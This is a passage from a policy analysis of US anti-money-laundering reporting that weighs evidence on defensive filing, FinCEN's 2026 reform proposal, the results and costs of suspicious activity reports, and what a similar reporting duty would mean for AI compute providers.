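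Some banks may also monitor their customers too little. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) found that American banks under pressure to profit adopt lax reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. Counties with more competition between banks had more SARs, apparently because they had more suspicious activity to report. A high number of SARs can therefore be a sign of lax banks as well as overcautious ones, and lower fines could make the lax banks even laxer.

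The American record as a whole supports a modest version of the theory. Officials, investigators and banks all describe defensive filing, so it almost certainly happens. Nobody has shown that the United States has passed the point where additional fines reduce the number of launderers caught.

### The 2026 proposal on enforcement

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to rewrite the program rules would also reduce the penalty risk for small mistakes. It distinguishes between setting up an AML program and maintaining it, as Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* explains. Regulators could still act against a bank that had never set up a proper program. If the bank had set one up, they would generally act only on a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. Examples of such failures in McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*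 include processes that don't adequately cover higher risks and data problems that seriously weaken a bank's ability to deal with them. A single missed report on a restaurant would presumably not count as such a failure.

The proposal would also require bank regulators to notify and consult FinCEN before taking major action over AML failures, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). Three of those regulators issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7. Federal Reserve supervisors would likewise give less attention to "isolated, technical, or immaterial" deficiencies, Morrison Foerster reports.

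FinCEN presents the rule as a fundamental reform. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule AML/CFT Programs* (2026), FinCEN argues that regulators now check mostly for technical compliance and should check whether a program is effective against the main risks.

Some lawyers and consultants doubt that much would change. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the agency brought civil cases over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures", so the proposal would largely write down an existing policy. In *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* (2026), K2 Integrity expects the result to depend on how supervisors apply the text, and notes that it keeps core features of a 2024 proposal that commenters had criticized. Others worry that the change would go too far, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement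 US regulatory reform*, describes a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. Gao and colleagues' finding about banks under profit pressure gives that worry some support.

In Takáts's terms, the rule would lower the expected fine for missing one transaction, which should reduce defensive filing. But it would not charge banks for useless reports. The largest penalties would remain, because they already concern broad failures. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, including one against TD Bank, and in August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations. A bank might still think that a long record of SARs is its best defense against a charge of systemic failure.

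Examiners could change that calculation by treating useless reports as a fault. Adams and Reese warn banks that a surge of low-value SARs after an enforcement action may look like a sign of weak controls. If examiners consistently took that view, banks would also have a reason not to file such reports.

The comment period on FinCEN's proposal ended on June 9, but both it and the Federal Reserve's version were still proposals in late October 2026. FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN finalizes it, so the new standard is unlikely to apply to banks before late 2027.

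### What would count as suspicious use of compute

A compute provider with a duty to report suspicious customers would face the same choice as the sisters' bank, but would know less about what to look for. Banks can draw on decades of laundering cases. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN published 12 alerts, notices and analyses describing the patterns behind crimes such as oil smuggling and sextortion. Compute providers have no comparable record of confirmed cases.

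It is also less clear what compute providers should suspect. A bank looks for signs of a crime, but training a large AI model is generally legal. A customer could be breaking export controls, paying with stolen money or preparing a cyberattack, and each would leave different traces. The table lists four things a provider can usually see without inspecting a customer's code or data.

| Visible to the provider | What might look suspicious | Innocent explanation |
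|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | A sudden jump, or use just below a threshold | A startup has raised money or reached its budget limit |
| Cluster layout | Thousands of chips with fast links between them | Any large training run needs them |
| Payment | Money from an unrelated company | An investor or parent company pays the bills |
| Location | Logins from a restricted country, or through a service that hides the user's location | Staff are traveling, or the company uses the service for security |

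Chip-hours and cluster layout can help a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, as Egan and Heim noted, but they do not show what the project is for. A provider could send the same bill for a model that designs medicines as for one that designs poisons. A provider that looks for unusually large customers may also miss a harmful project, since someone can download an existing model and run it on a few rented chips.

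Payment and location are more useful against export control evasion, because the legal question there is who receives the compute. A login from Shanghai is relevant if the customer says it is a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner. Several signs together would be stronger evidence, for instance if the company was also founded three months ago and paid through a third company. To know how much stronger, a regulator would need to find out how many honest customers fit the same description.

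### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when bad customers are rare. Suppose a provider has a test that catches 90 percent of bad customers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of good ones. The signs in the table probably perform much worse. The figures below are averages.

| Customers | Bad customers | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
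|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9 percent |
| 200 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 48 percent |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.9 percent |

The first row, where fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct, resembles a rule that covers every account, such as the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal on customer identification. The second row resembles a scheme for only the largest customers, as Egan and Heim proposed, and almost half the flags would be correct.

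That improvement comes entirely from assuming that bad customers are more common among large ones. In the first row, 1 customer in 10,000 is bad, and in the second it is 1 in 100. The third row keeps the small group but uses the first row's rate, and flags are right no more often than in the first row. If the test were weaker, catching half the bad customers and wrongly flagging 5 percent of the good ones, only about 9 percent of flags would be right even if 1 customer in 100 were bad.

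Nobody knows the true rate. Companies that cannot legally buy advanced chips have a strong reason to rent them in large numbers, which would raise the rate. But large customers attract attention and have more to lose, and many of them are well-known companies.

A small group does have an advantage that does not depend on the rate. The provider would have about 4 flags instead of about 1,000, so it could investigate each one thoroughly even if most were false alarms. Defensive filing would also do less harm. If a provider that feared a fine reported all 200 of its large customers, officials could still read every report, but they would no longer learn which customers the provider distrusted. The scheme would then work much like threshold reporting. If the provider reported all 100,000 accounts, officials would have the problem Takáts described.

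A regulator could ask providers to grade their suspicions, so that it could tell a cautious report on a probably honest customer from an urgent one. Italian banks already do this on a five-point scale. After inspections, the banks graded a larger share of their reports as high-risk, but the share that the authority itself rated high-risk did not change significantly. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed the new reports were more serious, or may have wanted to look as if they were trying harder. Compute regulators would therefore need to check providers' grades against what their own investigations found.

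## What the reports have achieved against crime

Governments collect reports from banks to reduce crime, but officials disagree about what would count as success. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) describes asking policy makers and prosecutors across the EU what AML policy is for. Their answers included reducing money laundering, confiscating criminal assets, fighting tax evasion and making sure that crime does not pay. They also included complying with FATF's standards, which a country could do without preventing any crime.

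Money laundering is hidden, so nobody can count it directly. The number of reports is a poor substitute, because it can rise with crime, with better detection or with banks' fear of regulators. Researchers have therefore looked at the money governments recover, the cases reports help with, and the number of convictions.

### How much criminal money governments recover

The best-known estimate comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), which puts worldwide criminal income at about $3 trillion a year and the amount that AML policy helps the authorities intercept at about $3 billion, or 0.1 percent. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, or roughly $100 for every dollar intercepted.

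The result can be reconstructed from two official studies. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated criminal proceeds at 3.6 percent of world GDP, or about $3 trillion in a world economy of $85 trillion, roughly its size when Pol was writing. The office also guessed that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2 percent of laundered money. Governments have to give some of this back. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2016 that EU countries froze about 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and eventually confiscated 1.1 percent. If governments everywhere keep half of what they freeze, as EU countries did, the UN's 0.2 percent becomes 0.1 percent, or $3 billion.

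The answer depends heavily on the recovery rate used. Europol's confiscation rate for the EU is 11 times Pol's rate for the world. Peter Reuter, a criminologist who has studied the system for two decades, gives a much looser limit of "less than 5%", according to Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. The table applies each rate to Pol's totals.

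| Share recovered | Money recovered from $3 trillion | Compliance cost per dollar recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (Pol) | $3 billion | $100 |
| 1.1 percent (Europol's rate for the EU) | $33 billion | $9 |
| 5 percent (Reuter's upper limit) | $150 billion | $2 |

Pol's global total of $3 billion looks low. FinCEN gives annual awards to investigators who made good use of bank reports, and the 37 cases nominated in fiscal year 2025 involved $1.1 billion in seizures, more than a third of Pol's total. The comparison is loose, because the cases may have run for several years and courts may order some of the money returned, but 37 cases from one country should not make up so large a share of a global figure.

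Pol calls the data "poorly validated" and says that the findings "cannot be definitive". An earlier article, *Uncomfortable truths?* (Pol, 2018), uses recovery rates only as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. The proxy can overstate the effect of AML rules because it counts money that police would have found anyway, through an informant or a house search. It can also understate the effect because it leaves out deterrence. If the rules deterred all trafficking, governments would recover nothing and the policy would score zero.

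Criminals also spend much of what they earn, so recovering 100 percent of it was never possible. A street dealer who pays for rent and groceries in cash does not need to launder the money, and leaves little for a court to confiscate.

The size of criminal income is a guess. The most widely quoted figure for laundering, 2 to 5 percent of world GDP, comes from a 1998 International Monetary Fund estimate. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* converts it to between $800 billion and $2 trillion for 2025. Those sums are 2 and 5 percent of $40 trillion, which is well under half of world GDP in 2025, so the dollar figures are probably decades old too.

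Newer estimates may be no better. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite one that puts criminal proceeds at $3.6 trillion, or 3.6 percent of world GDP, and laundered money at $2.7 trillion, or 2.7 percent. The UN study of 2011 gave the same percentages. The new figures look like the old percentages applied to a larger GDP, which would mean they aren't based on new measurements. If the true total were half of Pol's $3 trillion, the recovery rate would be twice as high for the same amount recovered.

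The recoveries from FinCEN's Rapid Response Program are easier to interpret. When fraudsters trick a victim into sending money abroad, the program asks foreign counterparts to freeze the payment. In fiscal year 2025 it took 392 referrals covering $362.6 million, of which partners froze $182.2 million and returned $95.5 million to victims. Most of that money would presumably have disappeared within days. But these cases start with a known theft, so they are evidence for sharing information quickly about specific payments, and provide little evidence about the value of reporting millions of customers in case one turns out to be a criminal.

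### What investigators do with 28.7 million reports

Financial institutions and others filed about 28.7 million Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) reports in fiscal year 2025. Of these, 21.5 million were currency transaction reports (CTRs), 4.8 million were suspicious activity reports (SARs), and 1.8 million were reports that Americans file about their own foreign bank accounts. The rest covered cash payments to businesses and cash carried across the border.

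Government users searched the data more than 63.9 million times. About 2.5 million of these searches went through FinCEN's own search tool, which 464 agencies can use. The other 61.4 million came from federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems. These totals count how often a person or software looked for a name. FinCEN does not report how many searches found anything, or how often a result changed what an investigator did.

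FinCEN also surveyed users of its search tool, and about 1,400 replied. Of these, 91 percent found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, 90 percent said it helped to identify new leads, and 86 percent had used it to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns in a footnote that response rates were below 80 percent and that nobody had analyzed how non-respondents might differ. People who use a database every day are more likely to fill in a survey about it. The response rate may also have been far lower than 80 percent. More than 12,000 people had access to the data in the previous year, according to FinCEN (2025), so if FinCEN invited all of them, only about one in nine replied.

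The most detailed figures come from the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). IRS criminal investigators searched the reports in 94 percent of cases, and 88.6 percent of newly opened investigations had at least one report on the main suspect, but only 11.7 percent began with a report.

The difference between the last two numbers is important because a case counts toward the 88.6 percent whether the report was decisive, mildly useful or irrelevant. The tax investigator who looked into one of the sisters for an unrelated reason still found her CTR, so her case would count. To interpret the figure, we would need to know what share of similar business owners who are not under investigation also have reports on file. Among restaurant owners, who handle a lot of cash, that share could be high. The IRS does not publish such a comparison.

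The IRS also gives a 98 percent conviction rate for cases with BSA reports between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, while its *Annual Report 2025* gives 89 percent for all its cases that year. The two rates probably use different definitions, so the gap is not good evidence that reports make convictions more likely. Of the cases that investigators recommended for prosecution, 88.6 percent had a report. For the overall rate to be as low as 89 percent, the IRS would have to win only about 19 percent of the rest, which is hard to believe. Sentences were, if anything, shorter in cases with reports, averaging 42 months, compared with yearly averages of 44 to 49 months across all cases.

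The FBI figures in FinCEN's review have a similar problem, because they don't show how many cases the FBI would have lost without the reports. In fiscal year 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" BSA reports and obtained convictions of 2,795. The share of active investigations with a link to a SAR or CTR ranged from 15.1 percent in international terrorism to 47.6 percent in organized drug crime. The low figure for terrorism makes sense if, as many researchers believe, attacks need little money.

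Cases that begin with a report are better evidence of what the reports achieve, because investigators might otherwise never have looked. About 327 of the 2,792 investigations the IRS opened in the year began that way. Some would eventually have started from another lead, but it seems unlikely that all would have. The reports therefore almost certainly bring to justice some criminals who would otherwise have escaped.

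The same data allow a rough check on the $10,000 cash threshold. About 30 IRS investigations began with a CTR. In 67 percent of investigations based only on a CTR, the main suspect had at least one report below $20,000 that combined several transactions. If the threshold had been $20,000, the IRS might have missed at most about 20 of these cases, and fewer if some suspects also had larger reports. The higher threshold would have removed some 14 million CTRs, if GAO's estimate of a 65 percent cut still holds. This comparison leaves out other agencies and the CTRs that help with cases already open. It is still more useful than the figure the IRS (2026) emphasizes, that nearly half of its new investigations had a suspect with a CTR under $20,000.

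### The claim of 275 investigations

Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute used the same figures to argue that the system does not work. His *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) compares the year's reports with an estimated 275 IRS investigations that started from them. The 28.7 million count is right, but the estimate of 275 needs correcting.

BSA reports of all kinds started 11.7 percent of IRS investigations. Of the cases that began with a report, 89.3 percent began with a SAR, 9.2 percent with a CTR, and 1.5 percent with a report of a cash payment to a business. Anthony wrote instead that SARs started 11.7 percent of all IRS investigations and CTRs started 9.2 percent, which would give 308 and 242 of an estimated 2,631 investigations. Anthony also had to estimate that total from earlier years, and the actual number was higher.

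| How the investigation began | With Anthony's estimate of 2,631 | With the actual 2,792 |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 275 | 292 |
| CTR | 28 | 30 |
| Report of a cash payment to a business | 5 | 5 |
| All BSA reports | 308 | 327 |

The figure of 275 matches the number of cases that began with a SAR, but it also happens to be the average of 308 and 242. Anthony does not show the calculation, so it is unclear how the figure was derived. The corrected total is 19 percent higher, which hardly weakens the argument, because a few hundred cases is still a small number for 28.7 million reports.

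A more serious objection is that the headline figure divides the reports sent to the whole government by the cases of one agency, which has about 2,000 special agents. FinCEN's review does not say how many FBI cases began with reports, and as Anthony points out, it omits the Homeland Security figures that earlier reviews included. Agencies with strong results would have good reason to publish them, so the missing figures are some evidence of weak results, but they do not show that the reports started no cases at these agencies.

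Anthony then assumes, generously, that BSA reports prompted all 5,957 FBI arrests, and gets a "success rate" of 0.02 percent. Dividing arrests by reports does not measure success. Suppose banks file 200 CTRs on a drug trafficker's front company, and the FBI uses all of them to trace the money and arrests the trafficker once. The rate would be 0.5 percent even though every report had helped. The rate also falls when more honest people handle large sums of cash or open foreign accounts, though the reports on criminals remain as useful as before. It can also be too high, because it counts arrests in which the reports played no part.

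FinCEN's survey has problems, but it is consistent with the IRS figure, contrary to what Anthony suggests. An investigator who once opened a case from a report can truthfully say so, even if the next nine cases came from elsewhere. It is therefore quite possible that 86 percent of users have opened a case this way while reports start only 12 percent of investigations.

Anthony's best argument, which does not depend on the arithmetic, is that if most reports become useful only after investigators have a suspect, the government could get the records then with a warrant. Anthony recounts that William Fox, the former FinCEN director, was delighted to learn that the FBI used the data, and then heard that it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address. In a proportionality test, Anthony's argument bears on whether the reports are necessary. Investigators would still need to know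 which bank to ask, but they can often find out through the 314(a) program. In fiscal year 2025, agencies' requests covered 6,883 suspects and drew 64,259 positive responses, about nine per suspect. Most agencies consider the program a weaker tool than CTRs, but Congress could extend it from terrorism and money laundering to other serious crimes. That would be less intrusive than keeping millions of reports on people whom nobody suspects.

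### Do more reports lead to more convictions?

To estimate what would have happened without the reports, researchers need to compare places or periods that differ in how much banks report. Counting cases cannot show this. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) compared 28 EU countries in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, using the number of suspicion reports per capita from 2006 to 2014 and the number of people convicted of money laundering per capita up to 2016. Because cases take time, they looked at convictions one to five years after the reports.

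Countries and years with more reports had more convictions afterward. This simple comparison could easily mislead, because countries define laundering and suspicion differently, so Jensen and colleagues compared each country with itself over time. The link became stronger, and a 10 percent increase in reports preceded a 7 percent increase in convictions a year later (a coefficient of 0.71).

But reports and convictions were both rising across Europe. Reports per person grew by almost 240 percent in the average country between 2006 and 2014. Anything else that rose over those years, such as smartphone ownership, would also have correlated with convictions. When Jensen and colleagues added a common time trend, the coefficient fell to 0.16, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Replacing the trend with a separate adjustment for each year gave the same figure. So countries whose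 reports grew faster than the European trend did not clearly go on to convict more launderers.

Jensen and colleagues suggest that political pressure may have led both banks to report more and prosecutors to bring more cases, though they stress that this is speculation. They also point out that the adjustment may remove part of a real effect. If all EU countries learned to use reports better at about the same time, the time trend would absorb the improvement.

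The data are also thin. Only 179 of 308 possible country-years had a conviction figure, and countries with weak institutions may have been less likely to supply one. The study measures only laundering convictions, so it would not capture a report that helped convict someone of drug trafficking instead. Jensen and colleagues cite Italian research in which many of the proceedings prompted by reports concerned offenses other than laundering.

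Other comparisons are cruder. A 2009 study, summarized by Jensen and colleagues, found that reports rose and laundering convictions fell in the United States, while the reverse happened in the Netherlands. The study attributed this to American regulators treating banks as adversaries and Dutch regulators cooperating with them. With only two countries, many other explanations would fit. Fracassi and colleagues note that countries with stricter AML practices tend to have less crime, but these countries also tend to be richer and can afford both elaborate regulations and good police.

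Strong evidence that reporting reduces crime would require comparing places where a rule applied with similar places where it didn't. Such comparisons are hard to make because most AML rules take effect across a whole country on the same day, and launderers can move their money elsewhere. The Italian study of bank inspections by Gara and colleagues came close, but it measured reports rather than crime. FinCEN's border orders may offer a better opportunity, since a check casher inside the zone has to report much smaller cash transactions than a competitor a few streets away. Researchers could compare investigations and seizures on either side of the line. They would have to account for customers who take their business outside the zone, but observing that movement would also help show how easily criminals avoid the rule.

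In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the existing evidence and found no sign that laundering is declining or becoming "more difficult or expensive". Price is a sensible measure because launderers who face a greater risk of getting caught should charge more. They did find evidence that the system helps police build cases against criminal enterprises. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) explains that SARs often supply extra details or corroboration in investigations of drug traffickers and human smugglers.

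Reuter called the overall results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched", Maryland Today reports. Nazzari and Reuter blame this partly on poor execution. Major banks have repeatedly broken the rules, supervision has been inadequate, and the United States has left important gaps, for instance by not extending the system to lawyers. Supporters can argue that nobody has properly tried the full system, but critics can reply that after several decades without proper enforcement, it is unlikely to get it in the next one. The critics' view seems more realistic for anyone deciding whether to copy the system, because a new regime will also depend on imperfect companies and regulators.

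### Ferwerda's list of costs and benefits

A cost-benefit analysis would show whether the reports help investigators enough to justify their cost. Ferwerda tried to produce one for the EU but could not find enough data for any single country. Ferwerda instead invented a country with 10 million people and American price levels, and filled in each item with whatever figures real countries had supplied, adjusted for population and prices. The analysis includes the cost of running the policy but not the cost of setting it up.

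| Item | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Duties of banks and other businesses | €22.1 million |
| Supervision | €14.3 million |
| Office that receives the reports | €2.9 million |
| Prison and other sanctions | €2.1 million |
| Police, prosecutors and courts | €1.8 million |
| Policy making | €0.9 million |
| Loss of privacy, delays and other inconvenience | Not estimated |
| **Total measured costs** | **€44.1 million** |
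| Confiscated money | €0.5 million |
| Fines on launderers | Unknown |
| Less laundering | Unknown |
| Less of the crime that produces the money | Unknown |
| Less damage to the economy | Unknown |
| Less risk to the financial system | Unknown |

Several of these figures are very weak. The figure for the largest cost comes from one Dutch report about 2007. The prison estimate comes from Ireland, which convicted about five launderers a year and estimated that each served three years, at €77,222 a year. Supervision could cost anywhere from €0.3 million to €112 million. The confiscation figure is based on Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia. Ferwerda reduced it because courts could have confiscated much of the money by convicting people of the original crime. Pol's recovery rate would need the same correction.

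Measured costs in Ferwerda's country are 93 times measured benefits, close to Pol's ratio of 100 to 1, but the agreement is mostly a coincidence. If that country's GDP were €300 billion, its costs would be about 0.015 percent of GDP. Pol's $300 billion in costs was about 0.35 percent of world GDP, a share more than 20 times as large. The recovered money, as a share of GDP, differs by a similar factor, so the two ratios are nearly the same.

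Because the benefits are unknown, whether the policy is plausibly worthwhile depends heavily on how much compliance costs. To cover its costs in Ferwerda's country, leaving aside the loss of privacy, the policy would have to prevent about €44 million of harm a year, or a little over €4 per resident. Preventing a few large frauds could achieve that. On Pol's figures, the harm prevented would have to equal about a tenth of all criminal income, and an effect that large would have been hard to miss.

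The benefits of reducing money laundering remain speculative. Ferwerda lists 25 effects that other writers attribute to laundering, from unfair competition to corruption, and finds that hardly any have empirical support. Some laundering may even help an economy by bringing in capital, though the underlying crimes still have victims. A government cannot calculate the value of reducing laundering without knowing how much harm laundering does.

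### FATF's ratings and the missing feedback

Since 2014, FATF has assessed how well countries' systems work as well as whether they have the right laws. Visiting assessors use a four-step scale, from low to high, to rate each country on 11 outcomes, such as confiscating criminal money and stopping criminals from misusing companies. In 2016 the United States received the highest rating for confiscation and the lowest for preventing the misuse of companies.

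The low rating fits the results of the shell-company experiments, so the assessors can evidently spot a weakness. But the high rating for confiscation does not mean that confiscation reduced crime in the United States. Pol (2018) argues in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* that FATF calls outputs and activities "outcomes". A country can get a good rating by showing that it investigates, prosecutes and confiscates, without showing that criminals are earning less. Pol also notes that the system's stated purpose was to reduce serious crime for profit, and that FATF never set a measurable target for this.

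According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the criminologists Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that the lack of reliable data prevents any proper evaluation, and that existing assessments, including FATF's, rest mostly on rhetoric and narrative judgments. They also found no analysis showing that a report in a country with strict criteria is comparable to one in a country where banks report almost anything unusual. If so, comparing report totals across countries is unsound, which is also a problem for Jensen and colleagues' own study.

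Better data would not be hard to collect. When closing a case, an investigator could record whether a report had started it, whether a search had turned up anything new, and whether other records would have served instead. Most agencies do not do this. The IRS is unusual in publishing the share of its cases that began with a report, and in March 2025 it started a program called CI-FIRST to tell banks which reports investigators find useful. It hosted more than a dozen global financial institutions in Washington that August and held larger regional meetings in September. FinCEN also runs meetings with banks and investigators, which it describes as an important channel for feedback. These meetings may improve the reports, but they do not produce statistics on how often reports fail to help.

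The IRS leads or takes part in teams that review SARs in all 94 federal judicial districts. In fiscal years 2023 through 2025, these teams seized assets worth $385.4 million, or about $1.4 million per district each year. To find out whether a new reporting rule or a better way of sorting reports increases seizures, the Treasury could introduce the change in a random half of the districts first and compare them with the rest a year or two later.

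### What "no evidence" means here

Nazzari and Reuter write that there is no evidence of a decline in laundering, but the rules may still have an effect. The study of EU convictions, for example, is too imprecise to show whether more reports lead to more convictions or fewer. Its adjusted coefficient is 0.16, with a margin of error from roughly −0.15 to 0.47. For a country that doubled its reports, this is consistent with anything from 10 percent fewer convictions to nearly 40 percent more.

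To show that the reports have no effect on crime, a study would need a margin of error small enough to rule out any worthwhile benefit. Nobody has measured laundering, or the crime behind it, anywhere near that precisely. The lack of visible results is still evidence against the more ambitious claims, since a system that had made laundering much harder should also have made it noticeably more expensive. It is much weaker evidence against a modest claim, such as that the reports reduce some kinds of profitable crime by 1 or 2 percent, because an effect that small would be hidden by the uncertainty about how much crime there is.

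A few hundred IRS cases a year would satisfy the suitability step of a proportionality test, but for the balancing step a court needs some idea of how large the benefit is. Deterrence could make the benefit much larger than it appears from the cases alone, but after more than fifty years of reporting the government has no estimate of deterrence to give a court.

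## What compliance costs and who bears it

Estimates of what it costs to comply with anti-money-laundering rules in the United States range from a few billion dollars a year to $59 billion, mostly because they include different costs.

The $59 billion figure comes from Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023*, a survey commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. GAO estimated costs at 11 banks for its 2020 report. FinCEN has published several estimates, the latest in April 2026.

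| Source | Costs covered | Method | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester Consulting, 2023 | All financial crime compliance, including sanctions checks | Average spending in a survey, multiplied by the number of institutions | $59 billion in the US, $2 billion in Canada |
| GAO, 2020 | Direct AML costs, without sanctions checks | Staff time, software and contractors at 11 banks | $14,000 to $21 million per bank |
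| FinCEN, 2026 | AML programs at banks and credit unions | Extrapolation from earlier surveys | $3.7 to $5.4 billion |
| FinCEN, 2026 | Reporting and recordkeeping only | Paperwork burden estimates | Over $6 billion |
| FinCEN, 2024 | Preparing and filing SARs | 1.98 hours per report, multiplied by wages | $327 million |

### The $59 billion figure

Forrester surveyed 160 managers in the United States and Canada, four-fifths of them American. It multiplied the average spending they reported in each country by the number of financial institutions there. The two national averages were $6.3 million and $9 million. Dividing the American total of $59 billion by these averages gives about 9,400 or 6,600 American institutions, depending on which average is American.

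The weak point of the estimate is its average, because none of the surveyed institutions had less than $100 million in assets and 62 percent had at least $10 billion. According to FinCEN, 2,514 American credit unions have less than $100 million. The two smallest banks GAO reviewed spent about $14,000 and $16,000 a year on compliance. If the multiplication included institutions this small at $6.3 million or more each, the estimated total is far too high, and Forrester does not mention any adjustment for size in its note on method.

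The survey also included costs beyond AML rules, such as checking customers against sanctions lists, because respondents gave the full cost of their financial crime compliance. Banks would presumably do some of this work even if no law required it, since they lose money to fraud.

LexisNexis's totals have risen quickly. For the United States and Canada together, it reported $31.5 billion in *Study Finds That Firms Failing to Leverage Effective Compliance Technologies Shoulder Disproportionate* (2019) and $49.9 billion in *LexisNexis® Risk Solutions Study Reveals Sharp Rise of Financial Crime Compliance Costs* (2021). For the United States alone, Egan and Heim cited $40.7 billion for 2022, so the 2023 figure implies a 45 percent rise in one year. Banks and other firms filed only about 7 percent more SARs that year. A change in who answered the survey could explain much of the jump. LexisNexis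 also has an interest in the result, and the study's first recommendation is to find the right compliance partner.

The figure has nevertheless become a standard estimate of what the BSA costs. The leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) used it in their June letter asking FinCEN for higher reporting thresholds. Anthony wrote that 335,000 financial institutions spend $59 billion complying with the BSA, but Forrester cannot have multiplied its average by anything close to 335,000. Most of the firms the BSA covers are agents of money services businesses, such as shops that send transfers for a larger company, and FinCEN counts about 307,000 of these agents.

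### What GAO and FinCEN found

GAO added up what each of the 11 banks it studied spent on staff time, software and contractors to comply with anti-money-laundering rules in 2018. It left out fines and indirect costs such as office space. The two largest banks, each with more than $50 billion in assets, spent about $15 million and $21 million. That was 0.5 and 0.7 percent of their operating expenses, according to ABA Banking Journal, while the community banks spent between 0.4 and 2.4 percent. The highest share was 4.9 percent, at a credit union, Banking Exchange reports.

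These figures are more detailed than the survey's, but we can learn little from them about the most expensive programs. GAO avoided banks that regulators had recently disciplined over AML, and such banks often have to spend heavily to fix their programs. The largest bank GAO studied trained about 11,500 employees, whereas the biggest American banks employ more than 200,000 people.

FinCEN's estimate for banks and credit unions has the same weakness, because it extrapolates from GAO's study and a survey of community banks. It puts average spending at $598,700 and median spending at $414,300. Multiplying these by the roughly 9,000 banks and credit unions FinCEN counts gives $5.4 billion and $3.7 billion, the two ends of its range. Multiplying a median by the number of institutions doesn't give total spending, so if FinCEN did the calculation this way, $5.4 billion is the better figure, though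 it still leaves out brokers, insurers, casinos and money transmitters. The American rules probably cost more than $5.4 billion and well under $59 billion. FinCEN says only that the cost "may be several billion dollars per year" and that public data are scarce.

Taxpayers also pay. FinCEN's appropriation for fiscal year 2025 was about $190 million, and the duties of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 federal examiners include AML compliance.

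Estimates for a single SAR differ even more. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) estimates that a report takes 1.98 hours, or about $75 at the 2019 wages FinCEN used. A Bank Policy Institute survey put the time at 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. At the same wages, 21.41 hours would cost about $810, which is between the costs per SAR at the two largest banks GAO studied ($499 and $1,325).

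The two estimates mostly measure different work. FinCEN counts preparing, reviewing and filing the report, but not running the monitoring software or going through its alerts. GAO found that completing and filing reports made up about 7 percent of what banks spent on the SAR requirement, and monitoring and investigating 83 percent. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs.

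A CTR costs much less, at $3 to $12, and takes about 19 minutes. At GAO's average of $7, the 21.5 million CTRs of fiscal year 2025 would have cost about $150 million. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would save roughly $100 million a year and spare many customers a report. That may be worth doing, but it would hardly reduce AML costs of several billion dollars. Larger savings would have to come from customer checks and the search for suspicious activity, which together accounted for more than half of AML spending, on average, at the banks GAO studied.

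Better data may come from a voluntary survey of compliance costs. The Treasury asked for comments on the proposal in April 2026, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026). A pilot would go only to money services businesses, through their trade associations. Firms with high costs have the most reason to answer, so FinCEN would need to check who replied. In an existing survey by CFES and AFC, which represent financial technology companies, nearly 40 percent of respondents spent more than $1 million a year on AML staff.

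### Why small firms pay a larger share

Some compliance costs are fixed, meaning a firm has to pay them however few customers it has. Under the 314(a) program, for example, every bank must search its records for the same list of suspects. One of the smallest credit unions GAO studied had seven employees and searched by hand, which took about eight hours per list and accounted for about a third of its AML spending. Most of the other banks used software that took an hour or less. But the software also costs money, and a bank with a few hundred accounts has few customers to spread that cost across.

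Audits, written procedures and staff training work much the same way. AML compliance costs averaged about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks GAO studied and 0.6 percent at the three largest.

Other costs depend on the number of customers and don't burden small banks more than large ones. Checking a new account cost $7 or $8 at the two smallest institutions and $44 at the largest. When the rule on beneficial owners took effect in 2018, the largest bank spent about $3.7 million preparing for it, or roughly $100 for each company account it opened that year. A small credit union that opened one such account spent less than $100.

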